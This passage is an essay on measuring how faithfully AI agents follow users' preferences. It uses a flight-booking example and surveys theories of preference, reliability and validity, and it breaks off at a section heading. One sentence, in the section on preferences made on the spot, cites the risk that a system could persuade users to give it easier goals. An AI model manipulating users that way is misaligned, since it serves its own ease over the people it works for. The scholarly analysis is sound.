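# What to measure AI agents against when people's preferences are hidden, inconsistent or disputed

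## What a preference-fidelity score compares

A preference-fidelity score measures how closely an AI agent's choices match what the person it acts for wants. Agents now send email, edit files and make purchases for their users, and the people who build or buy them want to know how far to trust them with these tasks. Evaluators can't directly observe what a person wants, so they have to use some record of it, such as an instruction or a past choice, and these records often disagree.

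*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) describes a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent may pick an itinerary with an extremely long layover, which she would rather avoid but never ruled out, and the ticket may be nonrefundable. Suppose, using invented figures, that the agent paid $1,400 for a ticket with a nineteen-hour layover, and the next cheapest cost $1,520 with a three-hour stop. Did the agent do what she wanted?

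### One booking, four verdicts

| Record of what she wants | What it holds | The booking is |
|---|---|---|
| Her instruction | "The cheapest flight", and no other ticket cost less | faithful |
| Her past bookings | Ten long-haul tickets, all with stops under five hours, most of them not the cheapest on offer | unfaithful |
| Her rating the same day | Five stars, in reply to a confirmation message with the price at the top | faithful |
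| Her approval a week later | Refused, once she had read the itinerary and thought about the night in the airport | unfaithful |

The agent bought one ticket, which is right by two of the four records and wrong by the other two. There is a case for using each record. The instruction is all she actually told the agent. She paid real money for the bookings. The rating is at least about this ticket. The later approval rests on the most information, though a bad mood or a fare sale during the week could have influenced it.

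*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists six things an AI system could align with: instructions, expressed intentions, the preferences that behaviour reveals, the preferences a person would have if rational and informed, their interests, and moral values. An agent that follows instructions to the letter can give a person exactly what they asked for and ruin them, as King Midas's wish did. The list fits this case fairly well. Past bookings belong with revealed preferences and the approval a week later comes nearer to an informed preference, but the same-day rating has no obvious place. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats preferences as layered across time horizons, so a system aligned to a person's preferences at one moment may misrepresent their longer-term commitments. Theories of preference disagree about which layer should take priority.

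The traveller is the *stakeholder*, the person whose preferences the agent is supposed to follow or take into account. (There can be several, for instance if a colleague flies with her.) The *reference* is the record an evaluator scores against. *Elicitation* is any procedure that gets a person to express a preference, such as a question, a rating, a choice or a written instruction. Even her old bookings came from something like elicitation, since a website showed her the tickets in some order and she clicked on one. A *fidelity score* measures how closely an agent's choices or predictions match a stakeholder's preferences, as given by some reference.

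People tend to leave out the last part of that definition, but it can change the score. In its simplest form, the score is m/n, where the agent makes n choices and m of them match the reference. Suppose the traveller gives the agent twenty trips to book, always with the same instruction, and the agent always buys the cheapest ticket. On eight of the trips, the cheapest ticket has a longer layover than any she has accepted before. On the other twelve, it is the one her past bookings suggest she would choose. The same twenty purchases score 20/20, or 100%, against her instructions and 12/20, or 60%, against her past bookings. The "match rate" in Ellis and Huang's own experiment is a score of this kind, with a person's later choices as the reference.

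If one of the four records were simply right, it could serve as a *gold standard*, a reference that evaluators accept as correct, so that any mismatch counts as the agent's error. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a checklist for reporting studies of medical tests, defines a reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has a condition. A gold standard would be a reference standard free of error. Researchers who follow the checklist also explain their choice of reference if alternatives exist, because a test's estimated accuracy can depend on the reference used.

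AI evaluation is often looser. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way of checking an AI system that rates the output of other systems. Evaluators collect several human ratings for each item, combine them into one "gold label", and treat agreement with that label as evidence that the system judges well. The paper argues that a gold label may not exist when the item is ambiguous or the raters disagree on principle. Combining the ratings produces a label even in these cases. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a benchmark of when agents should act and when they should check with the user, is more modest. It had three annotators label each scenario and treats their labels as an informed reference point, not as ground truth. For the flight, an evaluator could defend any of the four records as the best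 available for some purpose, but it would be hard to defend any of them as free of error.

The purpose matters because "fidelity" covers two jobs. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, distinguishes a model that acts for a person, which succeeds if the person feels well served, from a model that stands in as the person, which succeeds if it matches what they would actually say or do. A personal preference agent acts for someone by predicting what they would choose, but an accurate prediction can still fail to serve them well. If the traveller were booking for herself late at night, she might have bought the $1,400 ticket and regretted it the next morning. An agent that predicted her perfectly would buy the same ticket, and she would be no happier with it.

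The agent could also have asked a question. Pochampally separates asking for permission ("This ticket is nonrefundable; shall I buy it?") from asking for a missing fact ("What is the longest layover you would accept?"). If the reference is a finished booking, neither question matches it, and whether the agent gets any credit depends on the scoring rule. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) contains a close counterpart to the Melbourne case. For a business trip from New York to Florence, a simulated traveller wants the cheapest flight and hotel that meet preferences revealed in conversation. The assistant searched the catalogue and named a hotel and a flight, but it recorded neither as its choice. According to *PersonaChatBench*, deferring the choice served the traveller. The task's reward credits only recorded choices, so the assistant received no credit.

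### Repeating the answer and getting it right

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies to computer systems two criteria that social scientists use for any measurement, reliability and validity. A measurement is *reliable* if similar inputs, possibly at different times, give similar results. It is *valid* if it measures what it is supposed to measure, which for a preference reference is what the person wants.

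The traveller's instruction has the first property but not the second. If she is asked again tomorrow or next month, she will type the same words, "the cheapest flight to Washington". The instruction is about as reliable as a reference can be, but it omits the layover each time.

A little arithmetic shows why repetition cannot fix this. Jacobs and Wallach start from the case of measuring someone's height with a ruler. Each reading equals the true height plus an error, and if the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average of many readings settles on the true height. That works only if the ruler has no bias. So add a bias term, and let the thing to measure be the amount w that the traveller would pay to avoid one hour of layover:

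answer = w + b + e

Here e is random error, different on each occasion, and b is a bias that stays the same. Suppose w is really $25. The wait would be on a bench at four in the morning, but the evaluator asks only what she would pay to skip "an hour's wait", and she pictures an hour with a coffee and a newspaper. Her answers are $4, $6, $5 and $5. Averaging them removes e but leaves b, which is about minus $20, and collecting more answers would not reduce it.

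A wrong figure for the value of her time can change the verdict on the agent's choice. The cheaper ticket saves her $120 but adds sixteen hours to her trip. If her time is worth $25 an hour, those hours are worth $400 to her, and the agent should have bought the other ticket. At $5 an hour they are worth $80, and the cheaper ticket, with its nineteen-hour layover, is the faithful choice. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, states the general rule that random error is a problem of reliability and systematic error is a problem of validity.

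Past bookings can mislead in the same way. Suppose the traveller is now paying for herself, but her employer paid for all ten of those tickets and its travel policy ruled out long stops. An evaluator who pulls the records twice will get the same ten tickets, but they reflect the policy at least as much as her preferences. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep a memory of their users, criticises benchmarks of preference-following for treating stronger adherence as strictly better, even though a stored preference may no longer suit the user's situation. According to the survey, no current preference benchmark scores agents on correctly declining to apply a stored preference.

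Adding more judges also doesn't help if they all see the same incomplete information. Ten people shown a confirmation message that gives the price but leaves out the layover may well all approve the booking. Caban (2026) makes this point in *Measurement Without Validity* about panels that score agents in simulated conversations. If the simulation distorts how real users behave, raters who agree perfectly are reliably measuring the wrong thing.

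An evaluator cannot find out directly that the true figure is $25. Jacobs and Wallach describe several partial checks, one of which is to see whether different measurements of the same thing agree. They also warn that agreement with another unvalidated measure can be falsely reassuring. This happens in the flight case, where the traveller's instruction and her same-day rating agree because neither reflects the layover.

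They also insist that validity comes in degrees. "The cheapest flight" is a nearly complete statement of what someone wants on a one-hour route with only direct flights and one airline, but a poor one for a trip from Melbourne to Washington. An evaluator who tested the agent on the short route would learn very little about how it would do on the long one, even if the same person made the request in the same words.

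### Hidden, inconsistent and contested preferences

When two records disagree, a natural reaction is to collect more data. Sometimes that is the right reaction.

It is right when the problem is a *latent preference*, one assumed to exist in the person but seen only through answers or behaviour. On this reading, the traveller minded nights in airports all along and nobody had asked her. The remedy is better elicitation, and one well-chosen question before the purchase might have been enough. But this reading assumes she already had a preference. Fell observes that approaches to validating personalised models assume people have settled views, when some views are malleable. Someone who has never flown further than Sydney may have no opinion about nineteen hours in an airport until the agent's question leads her to form one.

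Preferences can also be *inconsistent*. Suppose the traveller knows the route well and has slept in that airport before. On Monday she takes the ticket that saves $120, and on Friday, offered the same two tickets, she takes the one with the short stop. No information is missing, so asking her again would only add a third answer. An agent cannot match both choices, so the evaluator needs either a reason to count one over the other or a score that allows for how often she disagrees with herself. The evaluator first has to rule out a change in her preferences, because, as Jacobs and Wallach point out, a measurement may fail to repeat when the thing measured has changed. If she hurt her back on Wednesday, Friday's choice is new information and doesn't contradict Monday's.

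With *contested preferences*, the conflict is between people. The traveller is flying with her brother, who is paying half and would happily sleep on a bench to save money. Both have clear, stable views, so better elicitation will only make the conflict plainer. Averaging doesn't help much either, because the midpoint between a three-hour and a nineteen-hour stop is eleven hours, which neither of them asked for. Somebody has to decide whose wishes count, or how to share the inconvenience, and that is not a measurement problem. Jacobs and Wallach reach a similar view about rival definitions of fairness. They argue that debates over what a concept should mean are debates about values, and should be conducted as such instead of being buried in the mathematics. A majority vote among annotators buries the debate in this way, since it settles whose view prevails without anyone having to argue for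 it.

Hidden, inconsistent and disputed preferences can produce identical data. Suppose that in ten records about the nineteen-hour layover, five accept it and five refuse. The records might come from one traveller who consistently dislikes long stops, but half the questions didn't mention the stop. They might also come from one traveller who changes her mind, or from five people who would take the ticket and five who would not. The reference is a five-to-five split in every case, so an evaluator can't distinguish the cases from the split alone. The evaluator has to know who gave each answer, when, and in reply to what.

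### Scores and autonomy

A misleading score does limited harm while a person checks every booking, but people use scores partly to decide when to stop checking. Caban notes that people use benchmark results to justify decisions to deploy agents, safety certifications and claims of regulatory compliance.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, defines autonomy as the degree to which an agent acts independently of user involvement, and distinguishes it from capability, which is how well the agent performs on benchmarks. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) grades autonomy by the role left to the user. As a *collaborator*, the traveller can change the agent's work or take over at any point. Before anyone pays, she sees the nineteen-hour layover and picks the other ticket. As an *approver*, she hears from the agent only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state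 or needs her consent for something consequential. The agent may not contact her about a cheap ticket that fits her instruction unless she has already required consent for nonrefundable purchases. As an *observer*, she can read the activity log and press an emergency off switch, but she finds out about the layover only after the ticket has been paid for.

The agent's mistakes will not average out over many trips either, because they all come from the same rule. If the eight bad bookings among the twenty trips all resemble the Melbourne one, the agent has saved her $960 (8 × $120) but taken 128 hours of her time, which at $25 an hour she would have paid $3,200 to avoid. Its score against her instructions is still 100%, so no one reading the evaluation would have a reason to check the bookings.

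People need not delegate only to agents with near-perfect scores. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) treats delegation as a choice based on a person's beliefs about the agent's values, its accuracy and its reach (what it is able to do). Being willing to hand over *any* decision to an agent requires near-perfect alignment. But where the agent's greater reach changes the problems it faces, the choice becomes an expected-value calculation, which can favour a capable agent with somewhat different values over a perfectly aligned one that can do little. This depends on the person's beliefs about the agent being roughly right. A traveller who knew that her agent had gone wrong on eight trips in twenty, all eight with long layovers, could sensibly let it book the direct flights and book the rest herself. If she has seen only the 100% score, she will probably let it book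 Melbourne to Washington again.

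## What could make a claim about someone's preferences true

The traveller said she would pay about $5 to avoid an hour of layover, but the calculation used an assumed true figure of $25. If $25 is correct, some fact must make it correct. Psychologists, economists and philosophers have proposed four main candidates for that fact: a stable quantity in her mind, the pattern of her choices, whatever she works out when someone asks, and what she would want if she knew more and thought harder. An evaluator who picks a reference usually relies on one of these, often without noticing.

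### A stable preference and a noisy chooser

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927 that each option produces an impression whose strength varies around a typical value from one occasion to the next, and that a person picks the option with the stronger impression at that moment. The economist Daniel McFadden later used a similar structure to model people's travel choices. In his models, an option's *utility*, meaning how much the person values it, has a steady part and a random part. On this view, a traveller has a latent preference, and a claim about what she wants is true if it matches the steady part, even if she once booked something else.

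The attraction of the view is that it explains inconsistency without concluding that people want nothing in particular. It also gives evaluators a way to work back from choices to preferences. In the formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, each option has a positive strength s, and

P(A over B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose the traveller chooses many times between a ticket with a three-hour stop and one with a nineteen-hour stop, with the prices held fixed, and takes the three-hour ticket 75% of the time. If the nineteen-hour ticket has strength 1, the three-hour ticket has strength 3, because 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. Suppose she also takes a ticket with a one-hour stop over the three-hour ticket two times in three, which gives the one-hour ticket strength 6. She has not yet chosen between the one-hour and nineteen-hour tickets, but the formula predicts that she will take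 the one-hour ticket 6/7 of the time, or about 86%. If she takes it only 60% of the time, the model is wrong about her.

AI researchers use a closely related formula. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual assumption, called *Boltzmann rationality*, that the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(βU), where U is the choice's expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she almost always takes the option with the higher utility. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with s = exp(βU). Her 75% implies that β times the difference in utility is about 1.1, the natural logarithm of 3, but it doesn't determine either number separately. A strong preference and careless choosing could produce the same 75% as a weak preference and careful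 choosing.

On this theory, an agent is measured against preference strengths estimated from many choices, so any single choice matters little. An agent that always booked the three-hour stop would be right every time, even though the traveler chose differently in a quarter of her own bookings.

But people's errors often lean in a particular direction. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list framing effects, loss aversion, anchoring on irrelevant numbers and misjudged probabilities. If most of the traveller's choices came from a website that put the price first, the formula would treat the effect of the page layout as strength of preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism in *Position*, a paper on the human ratings that developers use to train language models. A person's answers may vary because she weighs real considerations differently on different days, because she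 has no view at all (a *non-attitude*), or because she is responding to the wording or order of the options. Models that use this kind of formula do not separate these cases.

Defenders can add the known biases to the model and check whether there was a preference in the first place. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts often has a weak preference for A. They suggest several marks of a genuine preference: it persists over time, survives a change of wording, predicts what the person does and fits with their related attitudes. A latent-preference model of the traveller's layovers would produce strengths to two decimal places even if her answers had none of these marks. I would trust the model if her answers had all four.

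### Choices as evidence, or as the whole truth

In 1938 Paul Samuelson set out to do consumer theory without guessing what goes on in a buyer's head. If the traveller buys x when she could have afforded y, she reveals a preference for x, and if she is consistent, she will not buy y when she can also afford x. Her purchases are public, she spent money on them, and they can be tested for consistency, so on this view her purchase record is the natural reference.

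In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) distinguish two ways economists read revealed preference theory. Some treat a person's choices as evidence of underlying objectives that she really has. Others take "she prefers x to y" to mean only that she chooses x when offered the pair. On this second reading, her choices deserve respect because they are hers, and there is no further fact about what she prefers for an agent to get wrong. Bernheim, writing alone, traces this reading to the origins of the theory.

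Either way, mistakes are a problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) points out that someone who misses a goal within her reach did not necessarily want to miss it. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) gives the example of some retail energy markets, where competing suppliers sell exactly the same product under different tariffs and consumers often fail to buy from the cheapest. Hardly anyone wants to pay more for the same electricity, but an evaluator who scored agents against those purchases would give the top score to an agent that repeated the overpayment.

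Someone who defines preference by choice can reply that an evaluator may set aside choices made in confusion and rely on the rest. That is reasonable for the energy tariffs. But the evaluator then needs a way to tell which choices were confused, since they aren't labelled as such.

### Preferences made on the spot

Paul Slovic's 1995 paper "The Construction of Preference" questions whether people usually have existing preferences to reveal. In Ghafouri and colleagues' summary, people build a preference when they need one, from whichever considerations seem relevant at the time, rather than holding a complete ranking that a question or a purchase uncovers. The main evidence comes from experiments, including those on preference reversals, in which people rank a different option higher when the only change is how they are asked.

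The strongest point in the theory's favour is that experimenters can predict some of the shifts, which random noise would not explain. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a model of how people might build preferences in three stages, which are evaluate, commensurate and decide. The traveller first judges each ticket on several separate criteria, such as its price, how tired she will be on arrival and whether her employer would think it extravagant. She then tries to trade these judgements off against each other, but the result may depend on the context, or she may not reach any ranking. Finally, she books something. Her reasons might stay the same for years even if the weight she gives each one changes with the web page she is using.

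If this is right, "she would pay $25 to avoid an hour's layover" is incomplete without the circumstances of the question, just as "the shop is on the left" is incomplete without the direction someone is facing. The reference would be a set of her answers, each stored with how it was obtained, or a record of the reasons behind them. An agent could then be right about what she chooses on a page that lists prices first and wrong about what she chooses elsewhere.

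If the traveller's preference forms when the agent asks, the agent could ask in whatever way produces the answer that is easiest to satisfy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a similar danger in systems whose goals depend on the user's instructions, since such a system has an incentive to persuade the user to give it easier ones. But the way the agent asks only partly determines the answer. Ghafouri and colleagues hold that a constructed answer still carries partial information about the considerations a person weighs. And some preferences barely depend on the question. The traveller is very unlikely to want to pay $100 more for the same seat, however a web page presents the choice.

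### What she would want with better information

The economist John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show from their true preferences, the ones they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a fit state to choose. The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a similar test for desires, calling a desire rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts.

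People often apply this standard to themselves. Suppose the traveller accepted the nineteen-hour stop because she believed the airline would put her in a hotel. When she learns that it won't, she will probably say that she never wanted *that* ticket, even though she chose it.

No evaluator can record what a better-informed version of the traveller would choose, so her approval a week later serves as a rough substitute. Economists have also tried to calculate such choices. Infante and colleagues describe a method by Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker for a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey of hypothetical choices between risky treatments, but the answers contradict one another. The method fits a psychological model to the answers, including how much the patient overweights small probabilities and how much more weight the patient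 gives to losses than to gains. It then sets both to the values that expected utility theory requires and uses the corrected model to choose the treatment, so the doctor acts on preferences that the patient never quite expressed.

A traveller who knew everything about sleep, airports and her own future moods might be so unlike the actual one that her wishes would be a poor guide to what the actual one wants. A defender of correcting preferences can limit the corrections to mistakes that the actual traveller would recognise as mistakes, such as the one about the hotel. This helps with false beliefs, but it helps less when she has all the facts and still chooses differently on different pages.

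### The same behaviour fits opposite wants

All four theories use behaviour as evidence, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour alone cannot show what anyone wants. They explain a person's behaviour using a *reward function*, which records how much she wants each outcome, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into actions and includes all her skill, bias and confusion. An observer sees only the actions, and many combinations of reward function and planner produce the same actions.

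Take a traveller who faces two tickets, one with a short stop and one with a long stop, and always books the short one.

| What she wants | How she chooses | What she books |
|---|---|---|
| The short stop | Always picks what she wants more | The short stop |
| The long stop | Always picks what she wants less | The short stop |
| Neither more than the other | Books the short stop whatever she wants | The short stop |

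Watching her for another year would not help, because the three explanations predict the same booking every time. The argument applies even to an observer who knows exactly what she would do in every situation. But an agent that books the short stop scores 100% against the wants in the top row and 0% against those in the middle row.

For any behaviour and any set of wants, some planner would produce that behaviour from those wants. The consequences could be serious for an agent that acted on the wants it inferred. Drawing on earlier work by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever the agent does, its shortfall would be at least half the worst possible under some set of wants that it cannot rule out.

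Most readers will find the top row a better explanation, and the usual defense is Occam's razor, the rule that simpler explanations deserve more credence. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation (its Kolmogorov complexity). By that measure, the middle row is about as simple as the top one, because a programmer can turn one into the other by putting a minus sign in front of the wants and another in front of the planner, and the two signs cancel.

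Some absurd explanations do even better, such as that she wants to do exactly what she does and always succeeds. This needs little more than a program that generates her behaviour. Every explanation has to generate that behaviour, so none can be much shorter. A sensible account of a real person has to include far more, such as how strongly an irrelevant number raises the price she will pay, and why the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. Observers from different cultures also disagree about where her wants end and her biases begin, so her behaviour alone doesn't supply that boundary. A rule that favours short explanations will therefore tend to favour the absurd ones.

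The result depends on using a reasonable programming language, since one could always rig a language so that the sensible explanation was a single character long. The claim that sensible explanations are longer than absurd ones is a conjecture, which the paper supports with informal arguments.

Their solution is a *normative assumption*, an assumption about what people want or how rational they are that does not come from observation. People evidently share some of these, because they often agree about what others want and when others are making a mistake. Modellers make one when they use the noisy-choice formula and require β to be zero or more. The traveller's 75% fixed β times the difference in utility at 1.1. A β of −1 and a difference of −1.1 give the same product, but would mean that she wants the long stop and tends to choose against her own wishes. Ruling this out is sensible, but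 modellers did not learn to do so from her bookings.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a richer assumption called *resource rationality*, which is that people make reasonable use of limited time, memory and attention. This would explain why someone booked a bad ticket in two minutes at midnight, but it would be very hard to explain why someone reliably picked the worst ticket after studying the options for an hour. The assumption therefore gives more weight to decisions people made after longer thought. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say only that it may avoid the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered the idea and were doubtful, because it seemed extremely difficult to carry out and assumes that human goals roughly match evolution's.

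Other kinds of data can help too, as a poker example from their paper shows. Alice holds a very strong hand, and Bob can beat it only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and have inferred from his confidence that he will. The call looks the same in both cases, but an observer who could inspect her reasoning would see whether she estimated the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she called because she expected to win or to lose.

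Even this assumes that the observer has correctly identified which part of Alice's reasoning is about the cards. Asking her what she wants doesn't answer the argument either, because her reply is also behaviour, and a person who always chose wrongly might also describe her wants wrongly. People can still know whether the traveller dislikes long layovers, but anyone who scores an agent against her bookings is assuming that she is fairly good at getting what she wants, and should state that assumption.

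### Counting only the choices that hold up

Bernheim and Rangel look for comparisons on which a person's choices never conflict, without trying to find the wants behind inconsistent choices.

They begin by separating the options from what they call *ancillary conditions*. These are features of the situation that may affect a choice but should not matter to someone choosing on the person's behalf, such as the order of a list or which option is the default. To tell the two apart, they ask what changes when somebody else chooses. A red car is still red if a planner picks it, so colour is a feature of the option. The time at which a person chooses and the screen on which she sees the list are features of the act of choosing. The test suits AI agents well, because a traveller whose flight is booked by an agent still sits through the layover but may never see the web page.

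The rule is then that x is *unambiguously chosen* over y if she never chooses y when x is available, under any of the conditions that the evaluator admits. Take three tickets from Melbourne to Washington:

- Short: $1,520, three-hour stop
- Middle: $1,500, fifteen-hour stop
- Long: $1,400, nineteen-hour stop

Suppose a traveler chooses from every combination of the available options on two versions of a website, one showing prices in large type and the other showing total travel time.

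| Tickets on offer | Her choice, price page | Her choice, time page |
|---|---|---|
| Short, Middle | Short | Short |
| Short, Long | Long | Short |
| Middle, Long | Long | Middle |
| All three | Long | Short |

She never takes Middle when Short is available, so Short is unambiguously chosen over Middle. Short costs only $20 more than Middle and saves twelve hours. The other two comparisons are undecided, because she takes Long over Short on one page and Short over Long on the other, and her choice between Middle and Long also reverses. If the agent can choose from all three tickets, the evaluator can mark Middle as an error but has no grounds for ranking Short against Long.

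This is less than most evaluators would like, but the rule never ranks another available option above one she chose under an admitted condition. Among rules with that property, it settles the most comparisons. It also cannot produce a cycle, with x above y, y above z and z above x, provided the evaluator knows what she would choose from every finite set of options. An agent that followed it would therefore never take her through a series of supposed improvements that ended where she started.

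Sometimes it seems right that the rule leaves the question open. Bernheim and Rangel imagine a shopper who picks strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour on offer, but takes nothing when there are thirty. She may want no jam, or she may want strawberry but be overwhelmed by thirty jars. Her choices fit both explanations, and the rule allows both outcomes.

An evaluator can settle more comparisons by counting choices from fewer conditions. Suppose the price page hid the length of the stop behind a link. If the evaluator excludes choices made on that page, only the right-hand column remains, where Short beats Middle and Middle beats Long. Every comparison is then settled, and an agent that books Long has made a mistake. These conclusions depend on the decision to exclude the page. Bernheim and Rangel allow such exclusions but ask for an explicit justification, preferably an objective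 one. The hidden layover is a good reason to exclude the page, but other cases are harder. If she picks one option a day ahead and the other at the moment itself, one person will say that temptation spoiled the later choice, and another that the earlier choice was too detached from the experience. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that this dispute cannot be settled from the choices alone.

### Is there a consistent chooser underneath?

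Infante and colleagues call the unpruned rule "rather unhelpful" and consider the pruned one similar to a wider practice they reject, which the philosopher Daniel Hausman named *preference purification*. When a person's choices are inconsistent, the economist treats some of them as mistakes, reconstructs the preferences the person would have acted on without those mistakes, and tries to satisfy those preferences. Examples include the doctor's corrected model of the unconscious patient and any fidelity score that uses what the traveller "would have chosen if she had been thinking clearly".

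The objection is that purification presupposes an *inner rational agent*, a chooser whose complete and consistent preferences are distorted by faulty psychology. Removing the faults would then reveal the person's true preferences. But psychologists have not explained how this inner chooser would form its preferences, and consistent choice needs a psychological explanation just as much as inconsistent choice does.

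To test the idea, Infante and colleagues imagine Joe in a cafeteria. He takes the cream cake if it is at the front of the counter and the fruit if the fruit is at the front. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but unlimited intelligence, information, memory and self-control. If purification works, SuperReasoner's choice should reveal Joe's underlying preference.

SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. He still has to weigh one against the other, and there is no known way to calculate how. Suppose his reasoning doesn't settle the choice. He feels the same pull as Joe towards whatever is at the front of the display, and he breaks no principle of sound reasoning if he goes along with it, so his choices may depend on the display just as Joe's do. If a rational person must always have a ranking, SuperReasoner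 would have to make one up, and it would make little sense to say that Joe had it all along.

The argument does not apply to every mistake. Infante and colleagues accept that someone who overpays for identical energy has probably made a mistake, because price gives an objective ranking of the tariffs. The traveller's case falls between the tariff and cake examples. She was wrong about the hotel, and correcting that is uncontroversial, but the dollar value of an hour of her time seems much more like the choice between cake and fruit.

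Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, replies that purification does not need an inner agent. He distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes are coherent, and argues that purification can rely on the structural kind. An economist could then compare the traveller's preferences with a standard of coherence without claiming that a coherent chooser is hidden inside her.

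This seems to me a good answer to the psychological complaint, but coherence often leaves more than one way to repair a conflict.

Leonard Savage, who formulated a well-known set of axioms for rational choice, violated them himself when he considered two choices. The first was between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. The second was between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2,500,000. Like many people, Savage took the certain money in the first case and the chance of the larger prize in the second. He could have satisfied his axioms by changing either answer, and Infante and colleagues note that the theory does not specify which of the resulting patterns is more rational. An evaluator who purified his answers to fit the axioms would therefore have to pick a pattern for him.

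Hausman's own position allows a more modest defence. He treats preferences as judgements that people reach by reasoning about everything they think relevant, so they can be mistaken, as other judgements can. On Infante and colleagues' reading, he does not claim that sound reasoning always produces a complete ranking. He also treats preferences as evidence about well-being, and as better evidence when they are informed and undistorted, but denies that well-being consists in satisfying them. A purifier who follows him could correct the clear errors and leave the remaining gaps in the ranking. For the traveller, that would mean correcting her belief about the hotel and accepting that there may be no true ranking of Short and Long.

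### Preferences as the wrong target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that someone's true preferences are the wrong thing for many AI systems to look for. A preference is only an ordering of two options. It doesn't include the reasons for the ordering, so it gives an agent little help with options the person has never considered. If the agent knows only that the traveller once refused a long layover, it can't tell whether she would accept an overnight train. It could make a much better guess if it also knew that she refused because she can't sleep sitting up.

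They also argue that people sometimes have no preference between two options. A person may have to choose between staying in a democracy where she is at serious risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may find neither option better, yet not regard them as equal. A utility function cannot represent this, because it gives every option a number, so either one option scores higher or the two tie. People's preferences also change as they learn and reflect, so an assistant that serves someone for years would have to decide which version of her to satisfy. And there are some preferences that an assistant ought not to satisfy at all.

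One proposal is to align AI systems with the standards that suit their roles instead of with people's preferences. Under this proposal, a general assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant, and the people affected should negotiate and agree on what that ideal requires. An evaluator would then ask whether the agent behaved as a good assistant should, rather than whether it matched a person's choice.

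The proposal allows more preference matching than its title suggests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that matching can be appropriate for systems with a narrow scope, in settings where people are willing to trade their values off against each other, such as travel planning. The traveller's flight is therefore close to the best case for an ordinary fidelity score. The argument is much stronger against using the same kind of score for an assistant that also handles her career and her family.

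Preferences still matter under a role standard. According to the paper, judging whether an action was helpful involves estimating the goals of the person being helped. The people who negotiate the standards will also disagree, and someone will need to record what each of them accepts. But a role standard can sometimes be used to judge an assistant when her preferences cannot. If she has no true ranking of Short and Long, neither booking can be the one that follows her preferences, but a good assistant would still have told her about the nineteen hours before paying for a nonrefundable ticket.

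## Asking the same person again

A researcher can check a reference by collecting it more than once. In a *test-retest* study, the same person answers the same questions on two or more occasions. *Retest agreement* is the share of questions that she answers the same way each time. If she answers twenty questions in March and gives the same answer to sixteen of them in April, her retest agreement is 0.80.

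A person asked again after ten minutes may remember her first answer, which would make her look more consistent than she is. After two years, she may have changed her mind for good reasons, so a mismatch may not be an error. Researchers try to disguise the repeated questions by mixing them with others and swapping which option appears on the left. Repeat studies also depend on people coming back, and those who return for a fifth session are probably more careful than those who drop out after the first. Even someone who chooses between two options by tossing a coin will agree with herself on about half the questions, so an agreement rate of 0.80 is less impressive than it sounds.

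### Answers with no opinion behind them

*The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) used interviews in which the same Americans answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical issue, only about 13 people in 20 stayed on the same side from one interview to the next, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

Gradual changes of mind would not explain this very well, because they should have made answers four years apart match less closely than answers two years apart, and on most issues the two matched about equally well. Converse concluded that some people held settled views, while many others held none and gave *non-attitudes*, more or less random answers offered because an interviewer had asked. If the settled group never switches and everyone else tosses a coin, 13 in 20 implies that 30% have a view and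 70% don't, since 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.65.

Ghafouri and colleagues note in their review of this literature that people with no opinion may still answer a survey question, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that the pattern of answers shifts dramatically when the survey offers "I don't know". An evaluator who makes people pick one of two options will therefore get a complete reference, even for questions on which half of them have no opinion.

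The political scientist Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that vague questions caused much of the inconsistency in people's answers. A person with a real view will also give inconsistent answers if she reads the question differently each time. This random error doesn't build up over the years, so Achen's explanation also predicts about the same agreement after two years as after four.

### Switching when money or a kidney is at stake

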